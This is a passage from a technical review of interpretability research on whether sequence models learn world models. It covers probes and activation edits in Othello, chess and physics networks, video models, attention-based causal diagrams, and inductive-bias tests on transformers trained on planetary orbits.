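The Othello study by Li and colleagues made the method of combining probes with edits well known. In Othello, each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li and colleagues trained a model on 20 million games of random legal moves, giving it only the squares played and never the board. Its top choice was illegal just 0.01% of the time. Memory of whole games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they removed all games with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

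Linear probes trained to tell whether each square was black, white or empty got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% for probes on an untrained network. An untrained network still retains some information about the moves, which makes it a better baseline than guessing. Non-linear probes, which were small networks themselves, got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 25% on the untrained network.

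To test whether the model used this board, they edited it. They adjusted the activations until the probe gave a different colour for one disc, repeated the adjustment at each later layer, and let the model finish its prediction. If the model relied on the board, its moves should be legal on the edited board. They compared its top choices with the legal moves there and counted each illegal move included and each legal move omitted. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors per case to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for boards that no legal game can reach. Those unreachable boards can't have appeared in training, so memory of similar positions is an unlikely explanation.

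*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable. The model represents discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, not as black or white. The colour that counts as "mine" switches every turn, and a linear probe can't correct for that. With the new labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. Adding a fixed vector to the activations was enough to change a disc's owner, and it reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a quantity.

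Nanda and colleagues also found signs of a second method for finding legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal late in a game, so a cruder rule may be enough. Editing the model's internal board still changed its moves in these positions, so it still used that board.

### Many local rules

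These edits show that the model uses the board, but they don't show how it works the board out. It seems to rely partly on many small rules, each tied to particular squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron (a single unit of the network) that earlier researchers had found. Its rule is roughly that if a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. The rule is sometimes wrong, for instance when the line doesn't end in one of the player's own discs and so nothing changes colour. Other parts of the network have to correct such mistakes.

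Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. In the sixth of the model's eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. The researchers then switched off the neurons linked to one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. For squares away from the centre, this cut the move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but in most cases the move kept much of its probability, so other mechanisms must also contribute.

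A circuit model could likewise contain the correct output voltage and use it, yet calculate it with one rule for voltage dividers whose resistances add up to 10 kΩ and another for those that add up to 20 kΩ. Editing the voltage inside the model would not reveal this, but testing the model on a 15 kΩ divider might.

### A decoded chess board with little effect

Balogh and Jelasity, by contrast, found that most of the chess models they attacked with legal moves didn't seem to use the board position to choose their moves, even though a linear probe could read it from the last layer.

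Their main evidence compares two directions in activation space. One most increases the model's error in predicting the next token, and the other most increases the probe's error about the board. The two were almost at right angles in all 24 models, so a small change that spoils the decoded board hardly affects the move. The decoded board was also often right when the model was wrong. Under the attack meant to confuse the board probe, the next-token model trained on 10 million random games made illegal moves, only 14% of which would have been legal on the decoded board.

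This may be compatible with the Othello result, because the two experiments changed different layers. Balogh and Jelasity tested small changes at the last layer, where all that remains is to turn the activations into a prediction. Li and colleagues overwrote the representation of the board from the middle of the network onwards. A chess model could use its representation of the board in the middle layers and still carry an unused copy to the last layer. Overwriting the representation at earlier layers of the chess models would test this.

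### Overwriting a conserved quantity

Physical systems allow a similar test with quantities that stay constant over time, such as the energy of a pendulum without friction. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained small networks to predict a system's next state from its current one and asked whether they used such quantities. For the pendulum, the state consists of the angle θ and the angular velocity ω, and the energy (for a pendulum of unit mass and length) is

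E = ½ω² − g cos θ

They first fit a linear probe for the energy and scale its weights to length 1, which gives an energy direction û. Next, they take the activations h of one case and overwrite their energy component with that of another case, the donor, whose activations are h′:

h* = h + û(û · h′ − û · h)

If the original has a component of 1.2 along û and the donor has 2.0, the edit adds 0.8 in that direction and changes nothing at right angles to it. The network then completes one forward step from h*. Finally, they compare the change in the output, Δg, with the difference in energy between the donor and the original, ΔE, over many pairs:

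τ = correlation(Δg, ΔE)

If the output follows the donor's energy, τ is close to 1. If the edit has no consistent effect, τ is close to 0.

The procedure has two null controls. One uses a direction fitted to shuffled energy values, and the other uses a random direction of the same length. Both should give a τ of about 0. If either doesn't, an edit with no information about the energy can still move the output in step with the energy, and the result is void.

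They measured τ for two outputs: the network's own prediction of the next state and a target that depends on the conserved quantity. For the pendulum, this target was the largest angle it reaches, which its energy determines.

| System | Conserved quantity | R² | τ, next state | τ, target that depends on the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| LC circuit | energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
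| Particle attracted to a centre | angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |

The LC circuit passes energy back and forth between a capacitor and a coil. In all three systems, a probe could read the conserved quantity almost perfectly, but overwriting it had no consistent effect on the predicted next state.

### Which parameters changed

Liao and Cao froze the pendulum network and trained only a small additional output, or head, to calculate the largest angle from its activations. The network that predicts the pendulum's motion was the same in both tests, so the +0.97 describes the new head. Liao and Cao write that the energy direction comes into use "the moment the training objective rewards the invariant" (their term for the conserved quantity), which could be misread to mean that they retrained the network and it began to use energy.

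A head trained to calculate something equivalent to energy will respond to a direction that contains energy, so this result is most useful as a positive control. It shows that the edit can change an energy-dependent output, which makes it less likely that the −0.01 came from a badly fitted direction. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a more conservative estimate for the pendulum gave +0.17 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.28) instead of +0.97, while the next-state result stayed at −0.01.

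Liao and Cao did train whole networks on the conserved quantity in some other experiments. For a wave described by 32 numbers, a probe read the energy with an R² of 0.99 from a network trained to calculate it, but only 0.13 from one trained to predict the next state. The next-state network barely contained the energy in linear form, so the wave is a poor example of a quantity that is easy to read but unused. A pendulum network that they forced through a layer of only two numbers had the same problem. That layer carried the state, but the R² for energy was about 0.003.

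### Why a correct model may not use energy

A next-state rule need not pass through energy. Over a short time Δt, a simple pendulum simulator can calculate

new θ = θ + ω · Δt

new ω = ω − g sin θ · Δt

Neither line contains E. Liao and Cao generated their data with a more accurate method of this kind, and the energy drifted by only 0.0000065, although the simulator never used it to take a step. If someone added an unused energy value to that simulator's memory and then overwrote it, τ would be 0 and the predictions would still be right. An unused energy direction therefore doesn't show that a model's dynamics are wrong. Liao and Cao point out that the full state already determines the next one, which makes any conserved quantity redundant.

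The same applies to the voltage divider. Suppose a tester changes a model's internal value for the total resistance from 10 kΩ to 20 kΩ while R2 stays at 4 kΩ. A model that divides R2 by the total would change its answer from 4 V to 2 V. A model that uses the shortcut would still predict 4 V, but so would one that correctly calculates Vin / (1 + R1/R2) and never computes the total. An unchanged answer is more informative when the tester overwrites a quantity that every correct method needs, such as R1.

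The way τ combines cases can also hide an effect. The next-state test follows one coordinate of the predicted state. If that coordinate is the pendulum's velocity, more energy should make swings in both directions faster, so the velocity becomes more positive for swings to the right and more negative for swings to the left. With equal numbers of each, the correlation could be close to 0 even if the network used energy. Calculating the energy of the predicted state would avoid this problem.

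The same weakness may explain part of what Liao and Cao call an algebraic rule. They found that τ was near 0 for quantities that are not linear in the outputs, such as energy, but strongly negative for momentum, which is a weighted sum of the predicted velocities. They treat momentum as a confounded case because changing that sum automatically changes the output. One reported value for momentum, −1.02, is impossible because a correlation can't be below −1. Elsewhere they give −0.69 for the same system.

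### When one edit is too little

Liao and Cao regard their positive results as lower bounds, because a network may store the same quantity in several directions, and overwriting one leaves the other copies intact. When they tested heads of this kind, τ was 0.70 with 16 hidden units and 0.19 with 64, although R² was 0.98 in both cases. The wider network's output still depended on energy, so the test underestimated how much the network used it.

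The near-zero results for next-state prediction could also be the same kind of underestimate. To check for this, Liao and Cao overwrote 5 and then 16 directions at once in the pendulum network and still found no more effect than with random directions.

Video models can spread a quantity even more widely. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) tried to change an object's direction of motion inside a model. Editing along one to five probe directions had little effect, while editing along about 20 reduced the error from the intended angle from 82.9 to 11.9. The paper checked this with another probe, so the result shows that the edit changed the stored direction, but not that it changed a prediction.

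*Compact but Moving* (2026) points out that an edit's immediate effect on a model's output doesn't show that the model can sustain the change over later steps. It describes an earlier experiment in which an edit confined to four directions redirected a model of two moving objects for 12 steps.

### A fluid model and a link to unfamiliar cases

Liao and Cao also tested Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter model of fluid flow trained by other researchers. A probe at the middle of the network predicted the kinetic energy of the flow with an R² of 0.92. Overwriting it gave a τ of +0.06 for the model's own prediction and +0.85 for a new head trained on the same frozen activations. This much larger model shows the same pattern as the pendulum model, and the same caution about the new head applies.

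Their most practical result concerns failures on unfamiliar cases. They compared twelve models on a task that a model could solve either properly or by a shortcut. A probe read the relevant quantity with an R² of 1.00 in every one. They then calculated the deployment gap,

γ = τ for the target that depends on the quantity − τ for the next state

The models that relied on the shortcut had a gap of about −0.13 and an accuracy of 0.14 on unfamiliar cases. The others had a gap of about +0.66 and an accuracy of 1.00. Across all twelve models, the gap and the accuracy were correlated at +0.97.

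The experiment shows clearly that a probe alone can miss a shortcut. But the models form two tight groups of six, and any measure that separates two such groups will give a correlation close to 1. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the gap could rank models that rely on a shortcut to different degrees. The task was also designed to contain a shortcut, so it remains unclear how well the gap would predict failures in a model like Poseidon-B.

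### Physical signals in video models

Probes can find a good deal of physics in video diffusion models, even though these models often generate impossible motion. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three such models backwards on real and simulated clips to recover the models' activations. Some clips were physically impossible, such as those in which an object vanished or changed shape. In the best model, WAN-1.3B, linear probes distinguished possible from impossible clips with 81% accuracy. Linear probes on the compressed video that the network receives as input did no better than chance, so the network itself had made the difference linearly readable.

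They then added noise to one block of layers at a time while the model generated a video, and measured how much less plausible the result became. In WAN-1.3B, probes worked best at block 22 of 30, but noise did the most damage in the first nine blocks. CogVideoX-2B showed a similar pattern. In LTX-2B, probes worked best at block 17, but early and late blocks were more sensitive to noise than those in between. So the layers where a quantity is easiest to decode aren't necessarily the ones that affect the output most.

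The experiment doesn't establish where the models calculate physics. Noise in an early block passes through every later one and may degrade the whole image, not just the motion. Esmati and colleagues also measured plausibility with their own probes, which they acknowledge may be biased.

*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on simulated videos of rolling, colliding and thrown balls, for which the exact speeds and forces were known. For gravity and launch angle, probes of the activations had an R² at least 0.40 higher than probes of the input, even when the input was almost free of noise. Shuffling the labels reduced the R² to about zero.

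Kneifl and colleagues could also read a ball's speed after a collision from the part of the network that represents the frames before it. The model may not be predicting that speed, because these models process all the frames of a clip together, and information from later frames can reach earlier ones. But they could make the ball roll the other way by adding the probe's direction for backward rolling to the activations, which is good evidence that the model uses its internal representation of the direction of motion. For gravity, they showed only that the activations contain the information.

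### Reading causes from attention

*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to read a causal diagram from a sequence model's attention, without fitting a probe. Attention is the step in which the network combines information from different tokens. For each token, attention assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and the weights add up to 1.

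They treat the last layer's attention weights as the total effects in a linear causal model:

D⁻¹A = (I − G)⁻¹ = I + G + G² + …

A is the matrix of attention weights, D contains each token's weight on itself, I is the identity matrix, and G is the matrix of direct effects. The sum adds up the effects along every path. If token 1 affects token 2 and token 2 affects token 3, each with a strength of 0.5, token 1 has a total effect of 0.25 on token 3 without any direct link. To find the direct links, their program calculates the correlations that these total effects imply. It then removes the link between two tokens if they become independent once the values of other tokens are known. In this example, tokens 1 and 3 are independent given token 2, so the program removes the link between them.

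They also devised a confidence score that measures how clearly the attention weights separate dependent from independent tokens. They tested it on Othello and chess models trained on games between people who were trying to win. On games of random legal moves, the models were more likely to choose a legal move when the score was high. For Othello, the difference was statistically significant for sequences of 15 to 22 moves. Switching off high-scoring attention heads (parallel units of the last layer) also did more harm than switching off low-scoring ones.

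This suggests that the score measures something useful for legal play. It is weaker evidence that the diagrams are correct, because the main experiments compare the score with legal moves rather than comparing the diagrams with the true dependencies between moves. A familiar position could raise both the score and the chance of a legal move. Rohekar and colleagues accept that attention captures only associations, the bottom layer of Pearl's hierarchy. The causal links follow only if the method's assumptions hold, including that effects are linear and that no independence arises by coincidence.

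The method would also cause a problem for engineering sequences, because every arrow in the diagram points from an earlier token to a later one. That is reasonable in a board game, where later moves can't affect earlier ones, but the order of tokens in a netlist doesn't follow the order of causes. Listing R2 before R1 would reverse any arrow between them. In *ARCS*, the specification comes first, so no arrow could run from the resistors to the output voltage.

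## Retraining on a new question: the planetary-orbit experiments

Probes and edits examine a model without training it further. Researchers can also train the model a little more (fine-tuning) on a few worked answers to a new task, then look at how it fills in the rest.

Suppose a tester fine-tunes a model of voltage dividers to predict the current that a divider draws from a 10 V supply, using two examples: 2 kΩ with 3 kΩ draws 2 mA, and 6 kΩ with 4 kΩ draws 1 mA. The tester then asks about 12 kΩ with 4 kΩ. If the model already computes the total resistance, it only has to learn to divide 10 V by that total, which gives 0.625 mA. If it has only ever used R2, the easiest rule to learn links the current to R2. It then predicts 1 mA, because R2 was also 4 kΩ in the second example. Both rules fit the two examples, so which one the model learns depends on what it had learned before fine-tuning.

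Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into a general test in their 2025 paper. They call it an inductive bias probe, although it uses only the model's predictions, not its activations.

### Why a few examples reveal a bias

The test starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Loosely stated, if any function at all could have produced the data, all learning methods perform equally well on unseen cases, on average over those functions. In the divider example, the unseen current could then be anything. A method that does well on real problems must therefore favour some functions over others, and this preference is its inductive bias.

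A world model also narrows the choice to functions that depend on the state (for a netlist, the circuit it describes). If a sequence model has learned the world model, fine-tuning it on a small dataset should lead it to such a function. Many of these functions may fit the examples, so the tester scores the model on whether it consistently learns functions of the state, not on accuracy.

### Two measures for a finite set of states

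Take two different circuits, A and B, and write the netlist of each in two different line orders. This gives four inputs and two states. The tester gives each circuit a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tunes a copy of the model on a small dataset that follows those labels, and records its predictions for the four inputs. Then the tester starts again with new labels and a fresh copy. Four rounds might look like this:

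| Labels | A, first order | A, second order | B, first order | B, second order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Vafa and colleagues define two measures:

R-IB = probability of the same prediction for two inputs in the same state

D-IB = 1 − probability of the same prediction for two inputs in different states

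In the table, the two versions of a circuit get the same prediction in 6 of 8 cases, so R-IB is 0.75. Inputs from different circuits get different predictions in 8 of 16 cases, so D-IB is 0.5. A perfect learner would score 1 and 0.5, because random labels give both circuits the same label half the time. (The published scores are rescaled to make 1 perfect on both.)

A model that always predicts 0 gets a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of 0. A model that guesses at random gets the same D-IB as a perfect learner but a low R-IB. The tester therefore needs both metrics. The compression and distinction tests on the Manhattan taxi models were also needed together, but they examined a trained model's next tokens instead of what it learns when retrained.

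### The general version

Forces and positions vary continuously, so exact agreement is too strict. For two inputs x and x′, the general version measures how well the prediction for one can be worked out from the prediction for the other, over many fine-tuning datasets D:

I(x, x′) = −min over h of the average of ℓ(h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′))

Here m_D is the model after fine-tuning on D, ℓ is a measure of error, and h is a function that may adjust the first prediction to match the second. In the orbit study, h left the prediction unchanged and ℓ was the squared error, so I was the negative of the average squared difference between the two predictions. A value near 0 means the fine-tuned model gives nearly the same prediction for both inputs.

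The researchers calculate the same quantity for an oracle, a learner that receives the true state and fits the same datasets. They then group pairs of inputs by the oracle's value and average the model's values within each group. If the model extrapolates like the oracle, its averages match the oracle's values, and plotting one against the other gives a 45-degree line.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

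Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the usual type of network for language models, on 20 billion tokens from 10 million simulated solar systems with one to ten planets each. Its predicted positions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. The squared error of its predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

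In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 synthetic datasets of 100 examples each, in which the output was a random linear function of the state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. The results fell far from the 45-degree line. The model made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

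They also asked for a quantity that physicists care about, the gravitational force between a planet and its sun:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They first fine-tuned the model on our own solar system, with the true force given at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor. Next they fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on 1,000 others. They used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Five random samples of the test points gave five formulas:

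| Sample | Formula for the predicted force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. An oracle that averaged the two training cases with the most similar true states gave Newton's formula every time.

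Vafa and colleagues say that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions. A simpler explanation is that its predictions follow no short formula, so the search returned whatever formula happened to fit each sample of 1,000 points. The network still failed to apply Newton's law, but the five formulas probably don't correspond to five rules inside it.

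The comparison with the oracle is also slightly unfair. The simulated planets don't pull on one another, and each has at most a thousandth of a solar mass, so a planet's mass leaves almost no trace in its orbit. The oracle received the mass as an input, while the transformer had to work with the orbit. To help it, the researchers included two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the study with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where the motion reveals much more about the masses. The formula from that version was

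F ∝ m₁ / eʳ

which at least gets weaker with distance but is still wrong. In the test on our own solar system, they scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the planet's mass from the problem. The poor result there is therefore the hardest to blame on missing information.

### A walk along a line, and Othello

The same paper applies the two finite-state measures to simpler worlds. In one, a walker moves along a row of positions, and each token is a step left, a step right or a pause. Stepping off either end is illegal. In the other, the sequence is a game of Othello and the state is the board. The researchers trained five types of network on each. The last row of the table shows the control, a transformer fine-tuned from random weights.

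| Network | Five positions: R-IB | Five positions: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Before fine-tuning, every trained network's top prediction was legal at least 99% of the time. The scores were much higher with only two positions and fell as the row grew. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* also reports that success on the simplest examples faded fast as the examples became more complex. After training on 20 million Othello games, the transformer's R-IB was about the same as with random weights, and its D-IB was lower.

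The researchers then fine-tuned the Othello networks on three ordinary questions about the board: which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edges. Earlier training on Othello helped every type of network on every question. The transformer's accuracy on the first question rose from 75% to 96%. The transformer had evidently learned something reusable about the board, even though R-IB and D-IB barely detected it.

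Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores also do better on these questions, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97. But they give the correlations without signs, and their tables imply the opposite relation. They combine the two measures as R-IB / (1 − D-IB), which is higher for better scores. Across the ten trained and untrained networks, this ratio has a correlation of −0.96 with accuracy on the edge question. Much of that is due to an untrained RNN with a D-IB of 0.99 and the lowest accuracy, but without it the correlation is still about −0.4. These results don't support using the combined score to predict how well a model will adapt.

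### Grouping states by what may come next

If the networks don't extrapolate by the full state, they may use a coarser version of it. Two different Othello boards can allow the same next moves, and training a network only to predict moves does less to make it distinguish them. Similarly, in the row of five positions, the three in the middle all allow the same tokens.

To check this, the researchers computed D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. For the Othello transformer, it was 0.46 for same-move pairs and 0.63 for different-move pairs. It was lower for same-move pairs for every network in both worlds, so the networks were more likely to confuse those states. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba model to reconstruct the board, it often got discs wrong, but the board it produced frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves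 as the true board.

Earlier experiments found a representation of the Othello board inside a transformer and showed that editing it changes the model's moves. That finding and the retraining result can both be true, because a network may use its board representation to choose a move but not rely on it when learning to answer a new question from 100 examples.

A circuit model could have a similar weakness. After the line for R1, the notation allows the same kinds of line whether R1 is 1 kΩ or 12 kΩ. A model that learned mainly what may come next could treat the two cases as the same state and still write well-formed netlists, but it would have little information about resistance to use when fine-tuned to predict a current. If the training sequences included measured voltages, distinguishing the resistances would help the model predict those voltages.

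### What 7,000 unrelated tokens do to a map

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu and colleagues argue that the orbit model failed for reasons that are easy to fix. The first reason they propose is the encoding, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins that began training as unrelated tokens. The model needs the distance to the sun to find the force, and it can calculate that distance only if it has learned the bins' positions.

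They fitted a linear probe to the token vectors of the trained model that Vafa and colleagues had released. The probe recovered the positions of the bins with an R² of 0.86, far better than the 0 expected before training, but with large local errors. When they drew a circular orbit using the recovered positions, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds.

To see what controls the quality of this map, they trained small transformers on sine waves with different numbers of bins V and amounts of training data D. The results followed

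1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

so doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Longer token vectors stopped helping beyond about eight numbers. At 7,000 bins the improvement from more data slowed down, and cutting the vocabulary to 128 bins helped much more than adding data did. But with too few bins, the model can't state a position precisely, so the best number is a compromise that rises with the amount of data.

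The same problem may affect the component-value tokens in circuit generators such as *ARCS*, especially those for rare values. A developer can check this with little compute by fitting a linear probe that predicts log resistance from the value tokens.

A model can also take the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which makes the map unnecessary. Vafa and colleagues tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to small errors that accumulate when a model takes its own predictions as input. Their first continuous-coordinate model predicted that planets would fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target, so that the model learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates worked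 better than bins at every training set size. Without noise, they could do worse than bins when the training set was large, as it was in the original study.

### Ellipses from a long context, forces from a short one

Fixing the encoding did not produce Newton's law. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on a simpler set of orbits, with one planet and a fixed sun of constant mass, and varied the context, the number of past positions the model could use. They then fitted linear probes for the size and components of the force, and for quantities that describe the ellipse: its long and short half-axes, and a vector that points along the long axis and grows as the ellipse becomes more stretched.

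| Context | Force, R² | Ellipse, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

At context lengths in between, the results shifted steadily from one to the other. Liu and colleagues call the short-context model Newtonian and the long-context model Keplerian, because the latter seems to fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continue along it.

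The short-context result has a simple explanation. Over a small time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 · current position − previous position + acceleration · Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The third bends it towards the sun and contains the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A model that is given only two positions and predicts the next one accurately must compute something very close to that third term, so a probe should find it. The sun's mass never changes in these orbits, so the force per unit mass depends only on the planet's current position. An R² of 0.999 is therefore good evidence that the model calculates the right acceleration for this sun, but it doesn't show that the model has learned how force depends on mass.

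The long-context model predicted better because averaging over many noisy positions gives a more precise estimate of an ellipse than two positions give of a velocity. Training rewards only accuracy, so it favors using a long history when one is available. A developer who picked the more accurate model would therefore have picked the one with the poorer representation of force.

### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

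*The Observer Effect in World Models* raises the separate objection that fine-tuning damages what it is supposed to measure. The researchers repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size. They froze the network and fitted a linear probe for the force to a late layer. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. When they instead fine-tuned the whole network to predict the force, the correlation was 0.05. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's correlation was about −0.9, as if the sun pushed the planet away.

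They also found that fine-tuning changed the model's deeper layers most. Afterwards, individual neurons tracked the planet's speed and distance less closely, while mass was as readable as before. They attribute these changes to the fine-tuning data, in which the star's mass was always 1.0, although the original training data covered a wide range of masses.

This shows that the fine-tuning test can miss information that a network contains. The size of the gap is less certain, partly because the frozen probe seems to have learned from the broad range of systems in the original training data and the fine-tuned network from the narrow set, so the methods differed in more than whether the network was frozen. The learning rate for fine-tuning, which controls how far each step moves the weights, was also listed as 0.001, five times the rate that Vafa and colleagues selected for the solar-system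 test. A high rate makes fine-tuning more likely to damage what the network has already learned.

The narrow data can't explain all the original failures either. Our solar system has only one sun, but the five strange formulas came from 9,000 systems whose stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

The best formula recovered from the frozen probe was 0.1/r², with no masses, plus a leftover term made of sines, so it isn't quite Newton's law. Two simpler candidates from the same search had no 1/r² term. On the real solar system, the probe did well for most planets, but its correlation for Venus was only about 0.4 and its error for Uranus was about 70%.

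Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In the same paper, a network trained on simulated supernovae predicted them badly, and a frozen probe for their energy had an average error of 140%. After full fine-tuning on energy, the error fell to 18%, presumably because the network learned the answer from the new examples. An untrained network is therefore a useful control, and in the Othello study it showed how much fine-tuning alone could achieve.

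Vafa and colleagues could accept most of this and keep their conclusion. They asked what a model relies on when it learns something new. If a small dataset is enough to make it discard speed and distance, then those quantities don't guide how it extrapolates, even if a probe could read them beforehand. That matters to a user who plans to fine-tune a model, while the probe matters more to someone who plans to attach a small output layer to a frozen network.

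### The objective, the encoding or the context

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) call the orbit study the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. They argue that training must favour reusable mechanisms, because if nothing in training led the network to organise its knowledge that way, nobody can extract an explanation from it afterwards. *The Observer Effect in World Models* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same task, that models already learn approximate physics from ordinary training on prediction.

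Liu and colleagues think the model lacked a few general assumptions, such as that nearby places are alike and that recent events matter most. In the version of their paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, they say that spatial smoothness is required for learning any world model. That seems too strong, because the frozen probe reached a correlation of 0.91 in a repeat of the original experiment, and its estimates improved through most of the network's depth. Later layers may therefore make up for a poor map in the first layer. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the map could be stored in a form that a linear probe misses.

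Their experiments also don't isolate the effect of the encoding. Moving from bins to continuous coordinates changed the training objective from classification to squared error, and they used simpler orbits with a single sun. The effect of context length is easier to isolate, because the continuous models shared the same data and objective.

Other researchers are changing the training objective. *From Tokens to States* (2026) orders the options from predicting the next token, through predicting several tokens, to predicting the network's own next internal state. Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues go further in *world2vec* (2026), with a model that turns images into an internal state and learns how fast that state changes. They compare its predictions with what the images show up to 40 steps later. For a simulated pendulum, one version's forecasts of its internal state one second ahead had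 an R² of 0.59 after training on single steps and 0.90 after training on 20 steps. For a cart balancing a pole, the R² rose from 0 to 0.86.

In those two cases, longer training horizons didn't make the true physical state easier to read. R² stayed at 0.98 for the pendulum and 0.38 for the cart. The longer horizons did make the model consistent with itself over time, which is useful for control but isn't the same as finding the variables a physicist would use.

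Schmidt and colleagues did recover equations in a separate experiment on 71 chaotic systems. They trained the model on single steps and restricted it to equations with a few polynomial terms, so the restriction is a likelier reason for the success than the longer horizon. They also used the true states to translate the model's internal coordinates into physical ones before reading off the equations, and the example they show is one of the best cases.

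A tester could separate these explanations by training models on identical orbits with every combination of binned or continuous coordinates, short or long context, and one-step or many-step objectives. Each model would then get the frozen probe and the fine-tuning test, with the same labelled forces. Liu and colleagues used only linear probes, which showed that force is present in the short-context model. They did not edit the force representation to see whether the model uses it, and they did not repeat the fine-tuning test. It is therefore still unknown whether their Newtonian model would pass the test that the original model failed.

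### Does an ellipse-fitter have the structure?

An ellipse is a true and compact description of the orbit, because the same few numbers summarise every point on it. That makes it more than a surface statistic, and a model that has found those numbers has done more than memorise tracks. Liu and colleagues nevertheless treat ellipse-fitting as curve-fitting. They speculate, without testing it, that only a model based on forces could cope with something radically new.

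One test would be to push the planet. In their units, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves at speed 1. Suppose a rocket suddenly raises its speed to 1.2 in the same direction. The half-length a of the new orbit follows from

speed² = 2/r − 1/a

which gives 1.44 = 2 − 1/a, so a is about 1.79. The new orbit is a stretched ellipse well within the range of the training data. Two positions after the push look like the start of an ordinary orbit, so the short-context model should continue correctly. The long-context model would receive a history that is part circle and part ellipse, which no training example contained. It would probably go wrong until enough new positions had replaced the old ones.

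For this question, the short-context model has learned more of the causal structure. But neither model could predict what would happen if the sun's mass doubled, because that mass was the same in every training orbit.

### The state that the experimenter proposes

A tester must specify a world model before using the inductive bias probe. Vafa and colleagues list this as a limitation because a failure shows only that the model doesn't extrapolate based on the proposed state, not what it uses instead. Their analysis of legal next moves is one way to test an alternative.

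They argue that the probe doesn't depend on how a model represents the state, because it considers only whether two inputs share the same state. That is true of the finite version, but for orbits the representation matters. The shape and direction of an ellipse, the planet's place on it and the sun's mass contain the same information as position, velocity and mass. The 100 synthetic tasks were linear in position, velocity and mass, and the oracle worked from the same variables. A model that extrapolated smoothly in terms of ellipses would therefore disagree with the oracle even if it had captured the state completely. Replacing the linear oracle with a small neural network made little difference, but that network still started from the same variables.

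Running the probe again with ellipse parameters as the proposed state would show whether the original model was Keplerian or had no consistent scheme. The poor force predictions don't distinguish between these possibilities, because a Keplerian model might also predict force poorly. It could work out the force from the period and size of the orbit, but it would have to learn a complicated formula from few examples.

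Engineers face the same choice of variables. A tester could describe an amplifier by its component values or by its gain and bandwidth. A model might generalise well with one description and badly with the other, so the test should use the description that the model's users will use in their questions.

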